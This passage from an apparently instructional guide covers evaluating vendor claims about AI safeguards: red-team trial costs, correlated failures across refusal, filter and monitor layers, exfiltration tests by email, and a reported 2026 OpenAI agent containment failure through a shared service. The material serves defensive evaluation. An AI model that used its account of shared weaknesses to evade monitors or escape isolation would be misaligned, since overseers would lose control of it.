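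3. Count blocked replies during a trial in the office. If the filter blocks none of 600 representative harmless replies, the upper bound is 0.5%, which is the limit in the claim.
4. Hire two outside testers for a week to try to get a marked file out by sending documents and emails. At $100 an hour, they would cost $8,000.
5. Pay for the trial with 59 skilled attackers, which could cost $236,000, only if the filter still matters to the decision.

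The two testers in step 4 could refute the claim about leaks but not confirm it. If at most 1 attacker in 100 could succeed, the chance that at least one of two would succeed is about 2%, so one success would be strong evidence against the claim. If both failed, the upper bound on the success rate would still be 78%.

Confirming that claim by testing is probably impractical. 299 attackers would all have to fail, and at the claim's budget of $50,000 per attacker, the test would cost about $15 million. The vendor would do better to change the design. A fixed program could hold every outgoing email until the user confirms the recipient and the contents, and the vendor could then prove that no email leaves without a confirmation. Testers would still have to check that the confirmation screen shows the real recipient and that no other tool, such as the calendar, can send a file out.

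The vendor should finish any such change before paying for the large trial, since a different design might make the results out of date.

### Why the layers can't simply be multiplied

The vendor might reply that the customer has judged the filter in isolation. Suppose harmful text has to get past three layers: the model's refusals, the filter, and a new monitor that reads each finished reply. Each layer misses 1% of attacks. The vendor multiplies the three rates:

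0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million

This is correct only if the layers fail independently. Suppose instead that one attack in a thousand defeats all three, perhaps because it uses a language that was rare in all their training data. Each layer still misses 1% of attacks in total, so its other misses make up 0.9%. If those other misses are independent, the combined rate is:

0.001 + 0.999 × (0.009 / 0.999)³ ≈ 0.001001, or about one in a thousand

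The system is a thousand times weaker than the vendor calculated, and testing each layer separately would not reveal this. Making each layer ten times better at catching the other attacks would hardly change the combined failure rate, because nearly all of it comes from the shared weakness.

Testers can detect a weakness of this size without running millions of trials by sending the same 10,000 attacks to every layer and recording which layers miss each one. If the layers were independent, the expected number of attacks that all three miss would be 0.01. With the shared weakness, it would be about 10.

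OpenAI's containment failure in July 2026 shows how separate barriers can depend on one component. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI had isolated its agents from one another and from the internet, but they used a single internal service both to exchange messages and to get online.

Arguments can share a weakness too. Goodenough and colleagues describe earlier research that found two lines of argument don't always justify more confidence than one, and can in theory justify less if the second casts doubt on the first. A vendor might offer a proof about a program and a test that found no problems with it, but if both used version 1.3 and customers have version 1.4, that mismatch weakens both.

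### Wording the verdict

A verdict should be no stronger than the evidence, and its wording should make clear what that evidence was.

| Wording | When to use it |
|---|---|
| "No evidence offered" | The vendor has only stated the claim, or has supported it with an analogy |
| "Passed a fixed set of tests" | The safeguard stopped a known collection of attacks; give the number, the source and the version |
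| "No bypass found by the vendor's adaptive testers" | Skilled staff or contractors adapted their attacks to the design; give their access, hours and number |
| "No bypass found by independent adaptive testers" | The same, but outsiders controlled the test and could publish the result; say who paid |
| "Proved for this property under these assumptions" | A machine-checked proof covers the deployed version; state the property and list the assumptions |
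| "Bypassed" | Somebody defeated the safeguard within the threat model; give the date, the version and the effort |

The last wording replaces any of the others for the version and threat model it describes, unless the claim allowed for some successes. In that case the verdict should give the number of successes and of attackers. The table's order is only a rough guide to strength. For example, a proof about tool names is stronger evidence than a red-team result, but it doesn't help a customer worried about poison recipes.

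For the example system, the vendor could honestly write in its brochure: "We have proved that our tool-call program passes only listed names, assuming that the surrounding software and hardware work correctly. Our filter passed a fixed set of 1,000 tests. We have no evidence yet about leaks through email." A customer could act on this description, although it would sell fewer copies than "tamper-proof".

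### What to ask for in an hour

A reader with only an hour can't check a proof or rerun a test. The best use of the time is to choose the one failure that would do the most damage and ask the vendor four things about it:

1. What exactly do you claim will not happen, against which attacker, and in which version?
2. Which part of the system prevents it, and what does that part rely on?
3. What is the most successful attack anyone has made on it, and how long did it take?
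4. Who outside the company has tried, what access did they have, and may I read their report?

The third question is often the most revealing. A vendor who has tested seriously can usually describe something that broke and what the engineers changed afterwards. If the vendor says that no attack has ever worked, the customer should ask how many hours skilled people spent trying. Where the vendor has no answer to a question, the customer can write "no evidence offered" and assume the failure will happen when deciding whether to use the product.
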